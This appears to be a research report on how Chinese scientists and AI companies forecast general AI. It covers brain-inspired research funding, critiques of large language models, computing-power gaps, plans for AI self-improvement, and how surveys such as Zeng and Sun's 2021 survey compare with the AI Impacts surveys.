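The Chinese state was funding brain-inspired research before it had a national AI plan. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, trace the policy to a 2006 science plan that made brain science and cognition a priority. Poo, Xu and Tan (2016) quote the plan's goals, which cover the causes of brain disease, the mechanisms of learning and memory, and information-processing systems that work like the brain. Xu Bo and Tan Tieniu had a professional interest in the subject's importance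 to computing, since Xu directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Tan also worked there.

The China Brain Project, which is unrelated to de Garis's work despite the name, won approval in March 2016 as a fifteen-year effort. Two months later Xi Jinping publicly endorsed mapping brain connections to treat disease and develop intelligent technology. The government formally launched a major project on brain science and brain-inspired research only in 2021, according to Huanqiu.

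The national AI plan of 2017 called for "major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence", along with progress in several other kinds of AI. It also called for new theories of how brain-like systems could encode information, remember, learn and reason. From 2018, the main state fund for individual scientists had nine categories for AI inspired by neuroscience, from models of attention to chips. A brain intelligence park in Shanghai, attached to the centre that Poo leads, started in 2018 with a budget of 1.5 billion dollars, far more than de Garis's 3 million yuan.

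Hannas and Chang, two American analysts, believe that this work could give China a lasting lead in AI. They report a survey in which 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists, and 83 percent of those specializing in brain-inspired AI, expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI. The lower figure is probably more informative, because the specialists were predicting the success of their own field. Neither figure is about when general AI will arrive or whether a whole brain can be copied. CSET's *China AI Brain Research* describes the national effort since 2016 as an attempt to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, a broad aim that includes linking living brains to computers.

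The state is also pursuing approaches other than modelling the brain. CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non Therapeutic Brain Computer Interface Research* lists three Chinese routes to advanced AI: modelling the brain, training conventional systems on large amounts of data, and connecting people's brains directly to machines.

A Beijing city programme announced in 2015 comes closest to Huang's plan. It aimed to simulate the brain's structure, build devices that approximate it and then surpass its functions. After three years it had produced useful components, but not a brain. These were Peking University's fast artificial retina and Tsinghua's Tianjic chips. The second Tianjic chip had about 40,000 neurons and ten million synapses.

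Much of this research would be worth funding even if nobody ever built an artificial brain. Better brain maps may help doctors, and low-power chips have commercial uses. Tan's later view was that nobody needs to reproduce the whole human mind, and a government that agreed could spend heavily on brain-inspired AI for decades without trying to build Huang's machine.

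## When do they expect human-level AI by other routes?

Few Chinese researchers who expect AGI to come from something other than a copied brain have named a year. The clearest personal estimate is still the "ten or even twenty years" in Tsinghua AIR's 2024 briefing. That would be between 2034 and 2044, and the later date is close to Huang Tiejun's 2045.

The institute published the briefing without naming the speaker, but he is almost certainly the institute's dean, Zhang Ya-Qin. The speaker recalls holding the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with three of its founders, and Zhang was the fourth founder.

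Zeng Yi also said in February 2025 that people were still far from achieving AGI, despite rapid progress from more data and computing power, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI*. Ma's *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* summarises a collective report with a much more exact timetable, which ends with superintelligence in 2049.

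Company researchers have mostly forecast particular advances. Tsinghua and Zhipu AI held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent. None of the speakers gives a date for AGI in the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In November 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told a conference in Hong Kong that models would soon be able to cause harm in biology, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

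| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Year or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin (almost certainly) | 2024 | "True" AGI | Ten or even twenty years, so about 2034 to 2044 | Tsinghua AIR |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (almost certainly) | 2024 | Robots outnumber people | Within ten years, so by about 2034 | Tsinghua AIR |
| Zeng Yi | February 2025 | AGI | Still far off, no year | China Daily |
| Collective report presented by Yang Yuliang | 6 December, probably 2025 | Early AGI prototypes; partial self-evolution; superintelligence | 2030; 2035; 2049 | Ma |
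| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026 | A new method of building AI, beyond present training | 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | Memory that makes an AI seem like a person | At least a year, so 2027 or later | ChinaTalk |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | A Chinese company leads the world in AI | 20 percent chance in three to five years | ChinaTalk |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | AI that learns by itself | Already happening, gradually | ChinaTalk |
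| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | November 2026 | Models able to help cause biological harm | Soon | An ninh Thủ đô |

Averaging these dates would make no sense, because most of the company forecasts are about a step that might lead to AGI or about which country will be ahead.

### Ten to twenty years

Zhang did not say how he arrived at his range, but he thought AI still lacked the brain's energy efficiency. The brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. He estimated that large models were at least 1,000 times less efficient. A person answering a question uses only a small share of their neurons, he said, while a large model may have to use its whole network. He expected researchers to reduce energy use over many years, with separate projects each saving 20 or 30 percent.

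On those figures, closing a thousandfold gap would take 20 to 31 successive savings, or ten to sixteen years at two a year. That is close to his estimate for AGI, though he did not connect the two.

AGI doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need 20 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles, and many companies would pay for that if it could do a skilled person's work. AI's inefficiency is therefore a better reason to expect it to spread slowly than to expect AGI to arrive late.

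The briefing also gives a reason to think his range might be too long. One of the six trends Zhang listed was that models were becoming agents that plan tasks, write code and upgrade themselves to the next version. If models did this well, they could help researchers find the new algorithms he was waiting for. He did not say whether he had allowed for that.

His other forecasts will be easier to check. He expected that within ten years driverless cars would be normal and some homes would have humanoid robots. In 2024, most of the driverless cars being tested in Beijing's Yizhuang district still carried a safety driver.

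Although he expected human-level AI to be far off, in the same briefing he compared the existential risk from AI to that from nuclear weapons and pandemics. He wanted developers of the most advanced models to spend 10 percent of their investment on studying AI risks.

### Superintelligence in 2049

Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University, presented *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* at the Tengchong Scientists Forum in Yunnan. The organisers say it came from two years of meetings and interviews with scientists and industry experts. Ma treats it as the view of one organised group, without official status. Its dates therefore can't be credited to Yang or any other individual scientist.

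The contributors expect early AGI prototypes to be part of industry's core work by 2030. By 2035, they expect AI to be able to improve itself to some extent and jobs to change considerably. In 2049, superintelligence would make discoveries that would take people decades.

They argue that to count as AGI, a system must be capable of "self-evolution", which it cannot develop in a purely digital environment. It needs a body that can feel force and temperature, and it has to learn by trial and error in places its designers did not fully plan. AGI would then have to wait for better robots. The same contributors say that robots still have clumsy hands, a poor sense of touch and too little training data.

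Their dates don't fit this argument very well. If self-evolution is essential to AGI, the prototypes of 2030 will lack something essential, and full AGI cannot arrive before 2035. The claim about bodies is also doubtful. A program that writes software can run it, detect errors and try again, so it gets real feedback without a body. That feedback may not teach it physical skills, but it could be enough to help it write a better AI.

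The year 2049 probably reflects the report's format more than a forecast about superintelligence. It is the centenary of the People's Republic, and the contributors use it as the endpoint for most of their ten "visions". They also put widespread flying cars, early commercial fusion power and a unified theory of superconductivity in that year. Their date is better read as "by the middle of the century" than as a separate estimate four years later than Huang's.

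### Why many of them doubt language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, CSET, January 2025) collects statements from prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that large language models can become AGI by themselves.

Song-Chun Zhu is the harshest of these critics. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says that adding more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cannot produce AGI. In his view, these models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He also says they have no "cognitive architecture", meaning an organised set of mental functions like a person's.

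Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, complains that language models use too much data and computing power and are weak at logic. He says they can also lose old skills when they learn new ones, and that they do not detect their own errors or identify the causes. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, said nobody in AI research clearly understands what intelligence is. He agreed with the American critic Gary Marcus that the method behind ChatGPT would never lead to real intelligence.

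Others think language models have too little contact with the world. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, argues that human-level AI must be "embodied", meaning it must act in the world through a robot or something similar. Zhang Ya-Qin says language models do not truly understand the physical world. Huang Tiejun wants AI to process information from several senses in real time, because a language model learns from a fixed collection of data.

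Other researchers want AI to work more like the brain, without necessarily copying one. Xu Bo and Mu-ming Poo point out that developers enlarge language models by adding more neurons, layers and connections of the same few kinds, whereas a brain has many types of neuron and connects them selectively. Zeng Yi's team believes that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and evolution will be truly meaningful and beneficial to people. Almost no recent progress has come from such systems, which helps explain why Zeng thinks AGI is still far off.

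Many of these critics have a rival approach to promote, including Zhu, Zeng and Huang, who all lead or have led institutes with a stake in one. Tang's doubts deserve more weight because his company sells language models and gains nothing by belittling them. He thinks the gains from making models larger still have "a long way to go", but he does not think they guarantee AGI.

It is also hard to tell how common such doubts are. Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese papers on AGI and language models, reviewed 63 and picked out 24 as examples of research on the models' weaknesses. But several of the 24 try to improve language models, for instance by adapting them to specialized subjects or fine-tuning them more efficiently, and researchers who do this work have not necessarily given up on the models.

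Government plans show a similar pattern. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published a plan for general AI. Four of the five items in one section were about large models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied AI. Chinese officials were supporting alternatives while putting most of their effort into large models, the same method the Americans were using.

Hannas and colleagues think the alternatives might still give China an advantage, as its investment in solar panels did. But solar panels already worked when China began to subsidise them, and they needed to become cheaper. Nobody has yet shown that any of these alternatives leads to AGI.

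### Zhu's programme

Critics in China call the approach behind language models "big data, small task" because it uses a large amount of text to teach only one task, predicting the next word. Zhu wants a system that learns many tasks from a small amount of data, as the crow in his example does.

Zhu sets three requirements for a general AI. It must handle an unlimited number of tasks, including some that nobody defined in advance. It must be autonomous enough to give itself tasks. It must also be driven by values, rather than by data as a language model is. A child explores a room because she wants something, and Zhu thinks an AI without wants of its own, such as a language model that only responds to questions, will never learn as broadly as she does.

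Tong Tong, his simulated child, is an attempt to meet these requirements, and her tasks have become harder as her world has grown. At first she only had to stack toys into shapes. Then, in the apartment, she had to deal with parents, grandparents and a younger brother. In the interview that Geopolitechs reproduced, Zhu described a more recent task in which she had to go from person to person in the virtual town to find out who was responsible for a cat, apparently a stray that had scratched someone.

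The last task is much more impressive than stacking toys, because she has to decide whom to ask and combine what they tell her. But the simulation contains only the people and objects that Zhu's team put there, so if she does well, she may have learned to solve problems in general or just the kind that this team builds. Success in a world that another team had designed without telling Zhu would be more convincing.

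His institute also has its own test for AGI, the Tong Test. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, and checks whether the system follows five kinds of values, from basic concern for itself to concern for the group. No finite test can prove that a system can handle an unlimited number of tasks, so a pass would be evidence of generality, and more varied questions would make that evidence stronger.

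Zhu thinks the same values would make AI safe. He says people trust one another mainly because they share values, and distrust large models because the models have none. Built-in values might well work better than correcting bad answers one at a time. But engineers would still have to give the machine the right values and check that it had them. Liu and colleagues admitted in 2021 that it is difficult to constrain a network that represents values. Someone would also have to choose the values, and Hannas and colleagues expect the Party to do so. They think a general AI with socialist values would suit leaders who fear that language models will escape censorship.

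### What the other alternatives need

Zhang Ya-Qin would combine language models with physical laws and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and how they are related. This would help with a problem in mechanics, because the model could look up the law instead of guessing. Everyday knowledge is harder to write down, and a combined system would be as rigid as the old expert systems wherever it relied on handwritten rules.

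Xu and Poo want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's final answer, works backwards through every layer to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts them all. The brain doesn't seem to learn this way. Xu and Poo suggest learning rules like the timing rule that Poo helped to describe in living synapses. Such rules could use much less computing power, but companies would have little reason to switch unless the rules trained large networks about as well as backpropagation does.

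Language models learn from text that people had already written, but an embodied AI such as a robot has to collect much of its own data, and it can do so no faster than it can move. Simulations are faster but incomplete. In April 2024, Beijing's Haidian district adopted a three-year plan for embodied AI that included humanoid robots. The district had about 1,300 AI companies at the time, more than 90 of which were developing large models.

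### How the doubts have held up

Of the complaints, the one about reasoning has held up least well. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for the hope that reasoning would emerge as models got better at predicting the next word. By January 2026, the speakers at AGI-Next were treating reinforcement learning as a standard part of training. Yao Shunyu said it might raise the score of a model like OpenAI's o1 on mathematical problems from 10 points to 80. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, presented Kimi K2, a model that could take two or three hundred steps in a row using outside tools.

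Tang described how his company, Zhipu, deals with a weakness. After Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked it to write a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a one-sentence prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then gathered many programming environments in which a computer could check whether the code worked, and trained its model in them.

Zhu was right that more parameters would not be enough, since much of the recent progress came from a new kind of training. But companies applied that training to large language models, so the progress counts against his broader claim that those models are a dead end. His comparison of building language models to climbing Everest to reach the moon also looks too pessimistic, because a model that writes good code can help with almost any AI project, including his.

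Other doubts have held up better. In January 2026 Tang still listed long-term memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, among the things people do far better than models. Lin Junyang, then in charge of the technology behind Alibaba's Qwen models, was scathing about the memory features companies had added to their products. He said a model that keeps using your name does not seem very clever. He also described models that could pick out finer visual details than he could but could not tell left from right.

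How much AI's lack of a body matters depends on what AGI means. If it means a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work, it might arrive before any robot can tidy a kitchen. Tang and other advocates of embodiment would then have to show that a machine needs physical experience even to think well about law or mathematics. They may be right about some subjects, such as experimental chemistry, where getting an answer requires running the experiment.

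### What the companies want and what they expect

Most of what Chinese companies say about AGI describes what they want to achieve. In June 2026, Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. This is evidence that DeepSeek thinks AGI is worth a lot of money and effort, but almost no evidence of when it expects AGI to arrive.

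Zhipu's goals are more ambitious. On the day its shares began trading in Hong Kong, Tang told staff in a letter that it aimed to become a global leader in large language models within the year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). In July he went further, announcing in a memo that Zhipu would put AGI ahead of short-term profit. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The memo gives no target date. A founder who has just listed his company has good reason to sound bold, so Zhu's complaint that people use the term AGI to raise money applies more to such letters than to most other statements.

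Yang Zhilin also gave no date for AGI, but he gave a reason to pursue it. He quoted an argument from a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. He added that people should not let fear stop progress. His case for AGI would be the same whether he expected it soon or in fifty years.

Yao Shunyu told an audience in June 2026 that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, which NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports as his personal goal. He also called AI "a long-term game" and thought the second half was only just beginning. Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* presents the remark as a reply to people who said Tencent had been slow. A company that is behind naturally prefers a long race, so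 the remark is weak evidence that Yao expects AGI to take a long time.

His record suggests he tends to underestimate the speed of progress. In July 2022, while still a doctoral student, he connected a language model to Wikipedia and watched it answer a question by looking things up over several steps. He thought this would change things in five or ten years. He says in Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) that it happened faster than he had imagined.

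Yao's warning about biology is a forecast, and a more urgent one than any of his remarks about AGI. He said that all Chinese companies, and any others that release open models, need to take safety seriously. Tencent had just launched its Hy4 model and judged the model's biological abilities to be well below its own threshold for high risk, so he seems to have been talking about future models.

Lin's forecasts are the most cautious. He told the January conference that AI was improving at a steady, linear rate, though people experience it as a series of leaps. He said that even ChatGPT looked like linear growth to those who worked on such models. Small improvements can have large effects when they take a tool past the point where it becomes useful. If he is right, the date given for AGI will depend heavily on where one sets the threshold, and researchers may not notice much difference when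 AI crosses it.

Zhang Bo, who closed the conference, told company leaders that they probably do not need to think as far ahead as conscious machines. He said AI can already act on people's behalf but cannot yet bear responsibility for what it does, and he expected that making it able to do so would be technically very difficult.

### Computing power

Lin estimated that the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power for AI as China. He said American companies could use much of this for research on next-generation models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power. Yao Shunyu thought electricity was one of China's strengths and that the main bottleneck was chip manufacturing, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

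The gap in computing power seems smaller when measured in time. Li Guangmi, who chaired the discussion, said that each leading AI company's computing power grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth to a hundredth of the power is one to two years behind. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by using their chips more efficiently. In CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy still put the Americans several months ahead in September 2026.

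The speakers disagreed about whether China would catch up. Yao thought it quite likely that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years. Lin put the probability at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. Tang warned that the success of China's open models might be misleading, because the best American models are closed, and he thought the gap might even be widening.

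A shortage of chips affects who builds AGI first more than when it appears. Yao said that once someone has shown that something can be done, Chinese teams can usually work out how to do it within months. If that holds for AGI, a Chinese version would follow the first American one fairly quickly, so a Chinese researcher's forecast depends partly on how soon American labs are expected to succeed. A new method that needed far less computing power would change this, which may be one reason Tang was so keen to find one. He worried that a company could spend a billion or two making a model larger and gain very little.

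In practice the companies are still making their models larger. In November 2026 a Reddit user asked Tencent's Hunyuan team why its model had about 700 billion parameters when competitors were heading for three or even five trillion. The team replied that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one and costs less, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元姚顺雨团队：Hy4 仍有很大改进空间*. But it also said the next generation would be significantly larger, according to 聯合新聞網's *騰訊新AI模型將擴大規模 也會推出小模型*. Tencent evidently still expects gains from larger models.

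### AI that improves itself

Any of these forecasts could be far too late if AI begins to do most of the research. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu said this had already started. By his account, Anthropic's Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project, and the programming tool Cursor was retraining its model every few hours on what its users did. But he expected a gradual change rather than a sudden leap, partly because each kind of learning, such as getting to know one company's software or learning organic chemistry, needs its own data and its own measure of success.

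He also asked what would convince us if a company announced next year that its system had learned to teach itself, a question few forecasters answer. He suggested a trading system that makes a lot of money, or a solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve. Without an agreed test, two researchers could look at the same system and disagree about whether it could improve itself.

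The 95 percent figure covers only writing code, which is one part of research. If coding takes half of a project's time and training runs take the other half, AI that made the coding ten times faster would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the training runs would take as long as before. China's shortage of chips would hurt most during those runs.

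Zhipu has made self-improvement an explicit goal. In his July memo, Tang listed "fully self training" as one of four priorities and described it as a standard way of creating new knowledge by having AI systems play against each other. The other priorities were long tasks, autonomous agents and safety measures that grow with the model's abilities. CNA reports that Zhipu said in September it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a five-billion-dollar fundraising, or up to three billion dollars, on its next models and its "fully self-training system". The company did not say how it would divide the money between the two.

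Self-play needs a clear winner, as Lin Huimin pointed out about AlphaGo Zero. Two AI systems arguing about a new theory of inflation have no rules to settle who is right, and might learn only to persuade each other. Zhipu's plan is therefore most plausible for mathematics and programming.

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions set out a more detailed, five-stage path in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. At first, an AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later, it decides what new information or experience it needs, and it keeps adapting after its release. In the final stage, it keeps improving its own methods of self-improvement. The researchers count a change as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and the next system inherits it,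 so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

They give no timetable. They expect software engineering to advance through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and they want verified test environments to show that each update is safe and useful before anyone releases it.

There is some early evidence that the lower stages are possible. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds testing ways to train a 30-billion-parameter language model, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's scores rose modestly. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, called it "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AI by itself. He said that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that a system would also have to improve its own hardware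 and test itself thoroughly in the real world.

Bentley is right that four rounds of modest gains prove very little about the fortieth. But his conditions are stricter than necessary. Progress might speed up a great deal even if people still built the chips and ran the tests while AI did the research in between.

The five-stage paper is more concerned with cost. It argues that self-improvement is pointless if the resources needed to develop and test each new model are worth more than the improvement. If each round cost twice as much as the one before, the tenth would cost 512 times as much as the first, and a company would stop long before that unless the gains grew too.

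## What do surveys show about their forecasts and fears?

Zeng Yi and a co-author produced the most comprehensive Chinese survey on strong AI in 2021. About three quarters of respondents thought strong AI was possible, about as many wanted it developed, and more than two thirds thought it would pose an existential risk.

Zeng and his co-author concluded that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than foreigners do. But international surveys of AI researchers found that people who had studied in China, or in Asia generally, expected human-level machines earlier than other respondents did.

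### Who answered the 2021 survey

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng and Sun Kang, reports the results of an anonymous 13-question survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Sun worked at a centre for long-term AI that Zeng had founded. They posted the survey publicly and shared it on WeChat, in groups of friends and on personal feeds. Huang Tiejun joined the early discussions and helped them reach professional organisations.

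The survey received 1,049 responses, of which 1,032 were valid. About 29 percent of the respondents worked in AI, half as scholars and half in research and development. Another 27 percent came from other natural sciences, 5 percent from the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent from other professions. The overall figures therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people outside AI.

People who follow an AI ethics researcher on WeChat, or who fill in a form about strong AI, probably care about the subject more than most. Nobody can say how much this affected the results, because a response rate can't be calculated for a link shared among friends.

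The respondents closest to an expert panel were 63 fellows or distinguished scholars of BAAI or of three Chinese professional societies, for AI, computing and automation. Because the group is so small, chance alone could move any of its percentages by about ten points in either direction.

Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. They defined AGI as a system that can do every task people can, at a human level in all respects.

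| View | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | Over 76% of those in AI, with similar shares in other fields | 80.65% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with people | About 69% | 69.35% |
| People are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | About 69% | 75.81% |

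The gaps between the two columns are all too small to mean much. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, at 63.64 percent (about 35 of 55 people). Respondents outside AI were somewhat more likely than those in AI to see an existential risk.

The Chinese answers on feasibility look much like foreign ones. Zeng and Sun cite an American poll of 80 fellows of the main association for AI research, in which 75 percent thought people could achieve superintelligence.

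Those who thought strong AI impossible often said that machines cannot have the consciousness and emotions it needs, or that the brain is too complex to imitate. Others mentioned ethical problems and public opinion, which might stop people from building it even if they could. One of the respondents with honours argued that computers are still based on mathematical logic and so cannot reflect the probabilistic character of human society. That is a poor argument, because current AI systems calculate probabilities using ordinary logic circuits.

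### Which animal by 2030?

Zeng and Sun asked the respondents with honours which animal's level "autonomous AI" could reach at most by 2030. They defined autonomous AI as AI that adapts to challenges from its environment, as animals do to different degrees. The percentages they report correspond to 62 answers:

| Highest level by 2030 | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI not achieved by then | 27.42% | 17 |
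| The worm *C. elegans* | 8.06% | 5 |
| Fruit fly | 20.97% | 13 |
| Zebrafish | 8.06% | 5 |
| Rat | 16.13% | 10 |
| Marmoset, a small monkey | 8.06% | 5 |
| Human | 4.84% | 3 |
| Impossible to achieve | 6.45% | 4 |

About two thirds of the 62 distinguished researchers expected autonomous AI to reach the level of some animal by 2030, and the animal they chose most often was the fruit fly. Only 18 expected it to reach the level of a rat or higher, and only 3 expected AGI in Zeng and Sun's sense before 2030.

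Short of that, it will be hard to judge whether the forecasts were right. A language model can write sentences but cannot find food or dodge a swatting hand, as a fruit fly can. There is no agreed test that would place a machine between a zebrafish and a rat. The question suits researchers who expect AI to match the brains of simpler animals first and more complex ones later, as many in brain-inspired AI do, but progress since 2021 has not followed that order.

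### Why people who see the danger still want strong AI

In the survey, 68.41 percent of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk, and 77.13 percent thought people should develop it. These shares add up to 145.54 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. Of the 63 respondents with honours, 44 saw an existential risk and 49 wanted strong AI developed, so at least 30 held both views.

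This is less strange than it sounds, because Zeng and Sun asked only whether there was a risk, not how large it was. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was one in a thousand would answer yes, as would someone who thought it was one in two. The answers about coexistence suggest that many had a modest chance in mind. By the same arithmetic, at least 36 percent thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with people. They presumably meant that disaster was possible, but hoped or expected that it wouldn't happen.

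Asked to describe the benefits of strong AI in their own words, 73.06 percent of respondents named some, most often higher productivity from machines that take over or strengthen human abilities. Others mentioned convenience, help with dangerous work and the exploration of unknown fields. Another 3.97 percent saw no benefits, were unsure of them or thought the harm would be greater, and the rest left the question blank. The most common fear was that strong AI would be uncontrollable, and some respondents wrote of enslavement or "machine tyranny". Many also worried about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor.

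AI researchers in other countries similarly combine hope and fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In that survey, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

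Zeng and Sun infer that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority view. That is true of an outright, permanent ban, but the questionnaire had no question about when people should develop it or under what conditions. A respondent who thought strong AI should come only after scientists had shown how to control it could honestly have answered yes, and could also have supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. So the 77.13 percent figure doesn't reliably show how many would want to go ahead now, and it doesn't contradict Zeng's own warnings.

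### Does the survey show that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later?

Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years. The most common predicted date was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun then counted everyone who had chosen any date, including "after 2120". The total was 89.08 percent of all respondents and 87.88 percent of those in AI. They compared this with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the share reached 90 percent by 2109 among AI experts and by 2118 among robotics experts. Since 2120 is later than both years, they concluded that Chinese scholars may be less optimistic about the date.

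This comparison does not work. Walsh's years are when foreign experts thought human-level machines would be 90 percent likely, whereas 89.08 percent is the share of Chinese respondents who picked any date at all. If ten researchers all thought strong AI had an even chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2100, they would answer 2100 to Walsh's kind of question. But all ten might choose 2050 on Zeng and Sun's, which would bring the total to 100 percent. The total would also be 100 percent if all ten thought strong AI was a thousand years away and chose "after 2120". The sum shows roughly how many respondents did not answer "never", but it does not show when they expect strong AI.

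It may mislead even for that purpose. Up to 24 percent of the respondents in AI did not think strong AI was achievable, but only about 12 percent of them did not choose a date. Some of the doubters must have chosen one anyway, and by "after 2120" they probably meant never.

It would be fairer to compare the Chinese dates with the years in which foreign experts saw an even chance. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a typical answer of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance and 2075 for a nine in ten chance. In Walsh's survey, AI experts gave 2061 for an even chance and robotics experts gave 2065. The most popular Chinese answer, 2050, is not late compared with these even-chance dates, but the large group that chose "after 2120" could put the Chinese median well past 2050. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether Chinese respondents expect strong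 AI earlier or later than foreign experts do.

### The surveys of machine-learning authors

Better evidence on dates comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent in 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies.

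The researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within 15 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A group's forecast is the year in which its average curve reaches 50 percent.

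Respondents as a whole expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. Those from Asia expected this within 30 years and those from North America within 74. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were further apart, at 28 years (2044) and 76 years (2092).

The gap is probably not due to who happened to reply. After allowing for gender, seniority, number of citations and the form of the question, Grace and her colleagues still found that a typical North American respondent expected to wait almost three times as long as a typical Asian respondent. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. People from Asia were also slightly less common among the respondents than in a sample of people who had not replied, so unusual eagerness to answer does not explain the result.

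The researchers inferred each respondent's country from the university where they took their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved to other continents. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua and then went to work in California would count as Chinese in these figures.

In the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals, Grace and colleagues again found that people educated in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but by only 11 years. This gap is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap of 2016, because it is between Asia and all other regions combined, while the earlier one was between Asia and North America. Europeans' forecasts fell between those of Asians and North Americans in 2016, so including them would have narrowed that gap. The main text of the 2023 study does not separate China from the rest of Asia, and researchers educated in India, Japan or South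 Korea may differ from those educated in China.

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the worldwide results for 1,580 researchers. The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI was 2042, down from 2047 a year earlier. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the survey, has no regional figures, so it does not show whether people educated in Asia still expect HLMI sooner.

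The worldwide forecast of 2042 is close to the 2044 that respondents educated in China gave in 2016, when the field as a whole said about 2061. The rest of the field has since moved toward that group's forecast, which would explain why the gap between regions narrowed. This doesn't prove the group right, because HLMI has not arrived.

### What could reconcile the findings?

The surveys conflict less without the mistaken comparison with Walsh. Still, a large group of Chinese respondents in 2021 chose "after 2120", while the 2016 respondents educated in China gave an even chance by 2044. Several differences between the surveys could explain this gap.

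The wording of the question probably matters most. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Asian respondents gave 30 years (2046) for tasks and 104 years (2120) for occupations, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. That gap is as wide as the whole disagreement between the surveys.

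The answers about particular jobs were even odder. Asian respondents expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but gave 109 years for AI research, which is one of those tasks. Asian and North American estimates for truck driving were less than half a year apart, while for retail sales the Asian estimate was 10 years and the North American one 20. The gap between the two groups therefore varied by job.

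The wording also affects forecasts outside Asia. In the latest round, according to Portfolio, the worldwide forecast was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and the researchers do not know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations may imagine companies actually replacing their staff, or may picture physical work more vividly.

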